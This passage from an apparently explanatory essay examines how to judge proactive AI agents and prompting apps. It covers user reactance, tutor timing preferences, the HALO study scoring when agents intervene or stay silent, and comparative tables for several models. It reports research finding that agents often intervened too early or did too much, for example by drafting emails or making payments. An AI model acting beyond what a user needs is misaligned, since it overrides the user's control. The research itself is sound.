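Threats to autonomy may still be harmful. The autonomy question seems to have asked how important it was to preserve the pupil's time and autonomy, rather than whether the tutor threatened them. The analysis also compared pupils who expected to be equally annoyed. If a threat to freedom leads people to resist partly by making them angry, holding annoyance constant removes much of its effect. Li and colleagues suggest that concerns about autonomy may work through annoyance.

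A designer can't reliably detect reactance from acceptance, because people refuse prompts for many other reasons and people who feel reactance may still accept. Suppose 20 of an app's 100 users feel that a prompt threatens their freedom, and half of them tap "yes" anyway. Of the other 80, 24 refuse because they are busy. Only ten of the 34 refusals in the log involve reactance, and the ten users who felt reactance but accepted are logged as acceptances. The students with compulsory running apps show how someone can comply and resent it.

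The pupils hadn't used such a tutor, so their "acceptance" was also approval of an idea. Their answers may be more useful as a guide to timing. About 74% wanted help when they were stuck partway through a problem, but only 23% wanted it when they were distracted. Just over half preferred small hints that became stronger if needed, while 24% wanted help only on request. They were much more willing to let the tutor use their problem-solving steps (75%) than data on their attention (35%). A tutor that responded to mistakes rather than signs of distraction would therefore fit their preferences on both timing and privacy.

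### Judging silence

Researchers usually ask people about messages they received and rarely about the times a system stayed silent. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge both.

The study used 400 scenarios about 50 fictional people. Each scenario is a sequence of four to six events in apps such as email, calendar and chat. At a given point, an AI agent sees the events so far and can search the person's records. It then either does nothing or takes one action, such as alerting the person, drafting an email or making a payment. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of these decisions by ten AI models. When the agent did nothing, they accepted the decision if it was right to hold back and rejected it if the person needed help. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it was too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

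The annotators rejected 3,575 decisions. In 61% of these, the agent had intervened too early or done too much.

Pei and colleagues also compared two pairs of models at the same points in the same scenarios, with the same annotator judging both:

| More active model | Less active model | Shared decisions | Difference in interventions | Difference in acceptable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen 3.5 9B | 201 | +27.4 points | +14.4 points |
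| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 623 | +28.9 points | −14.8 points |

The less active Qwen model often failed to help or helped too little. The more active one made those errors much less often, and its premature or excessive interventions were only 6 points more common. In the Gemini pair, they were 21.5 points more common in the more active model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened about 180 more times than Flash, and the annotators accepted about 37 more of its interventions. But they accepted about 129 fewer of its decisions to stay silent, so it made about 92 fewer acceptable decisions overall. A log of accepted messages would include the gain of 37 but not the loss of 129.

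The same problem appears when comparing different companies' models. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, cover 800 decisions by each model:

| Model | Interventions | Accepted interventions | Accepted silences | All acceptable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 559 | 401 | 182 | 583 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 546 | 358 | 200 | 558 |
| Grok 4.7 | 771 | 500 | 22 | 522 |
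| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 769 | 416 | 30 | 446 |

Flash and Opus made more acceptable decisions than the other eight models. By the number of accepted interventions alone, Grok would come first, Flash fifth and Opus eighth. The acceptance rate is a better guide here, because Flash ranks first on it at 72%. But it still leaves out the times a system was right to stay silent, and a system could raise its rate by staying silent when someone needed help.

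These comparisons don't show that intervening more often caused the differences, because the models also differ in other ways, including what information they looked up. The annotators had similar backgrounds and were judging on behalf of fictional people, who might have disagreed with them. Each decision started afresh, so nobody could tire of the agent. The researchers designed every scenario to include a point when helping would be too early, so the results can't show how often silence is right in everyday life. Silence is probably right far more often there than in HALO, since most moments of an ordinary day don't need a message.

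Judgements of an intervention also depend on how much control the user keeps. In a study reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants sometimes had to choose between an agent that offered better content and one that intervened as much as the user wanted. They chose the incomplete but suitably limited help 68% of the time when the user had to approve actions first, but only 15% of the time when the user had delegated the task completely. A reminder and an automatic booking may therefore need different timing policies, even if both concern the same appointment.

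### The limits of asking

Most of these samples are small. If the ten game players were a random sample, four objections would be compatible with a true objection rate from about 12% to 74%. Qadri and colleagues chose people with contrasting opinions, so their interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

A single verdict on a message can also mix up whether someone wants the help with whether they want it at that moment. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) analysed 70 occasions when a human operator, playing the part of an AI assistant, stepped in unprompted. The researchers considered what kind of help each message offered separately from whether and how the operator should have offered it. Questions to users about messages need the same separation.

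Users looking back on a prompt know things that the system didn't know when it sent it. Ruth may be glad of a prompt to go for a walk if she enjoys the walk, and blame the same prompt if it rains, although the app had the same information both times. Memory is also unreliable. One PAUL participant reported receiving no reminders when the log showed that some had been received. Asking sooner reduces forgetting but may record a passing irritation. *Constructive Alignment* mentions requiring endorsement over a period instead of at a single point, which in practice would mean asking more than once.

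People who say they want to be pushed are the hardest to interpret. One Team Agent user wanted it to challenge people as a good programme manager would, but also said people dislike feeling "babysat" by an agent. Like Ellie, this person might sincerely want a push and still dislike it when it comes. Some irritation may be part of what such users have asked for, so it doesn't prove that a prompt was a mistake. But people who say in general terms that they want a push don't specify when, how often or in what tone, and they may say it because it sounds more disciplined than asking to be left alone.

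An app could ask these users to choose the times in advance, as the writers did, and then ask a few days later about some of the prompts it sent and some of the times it sent none. A user who still wants the 20:15 prompt after receiving it for two weeks gives better evidence than one who agreed to it before the first prompt arrived.
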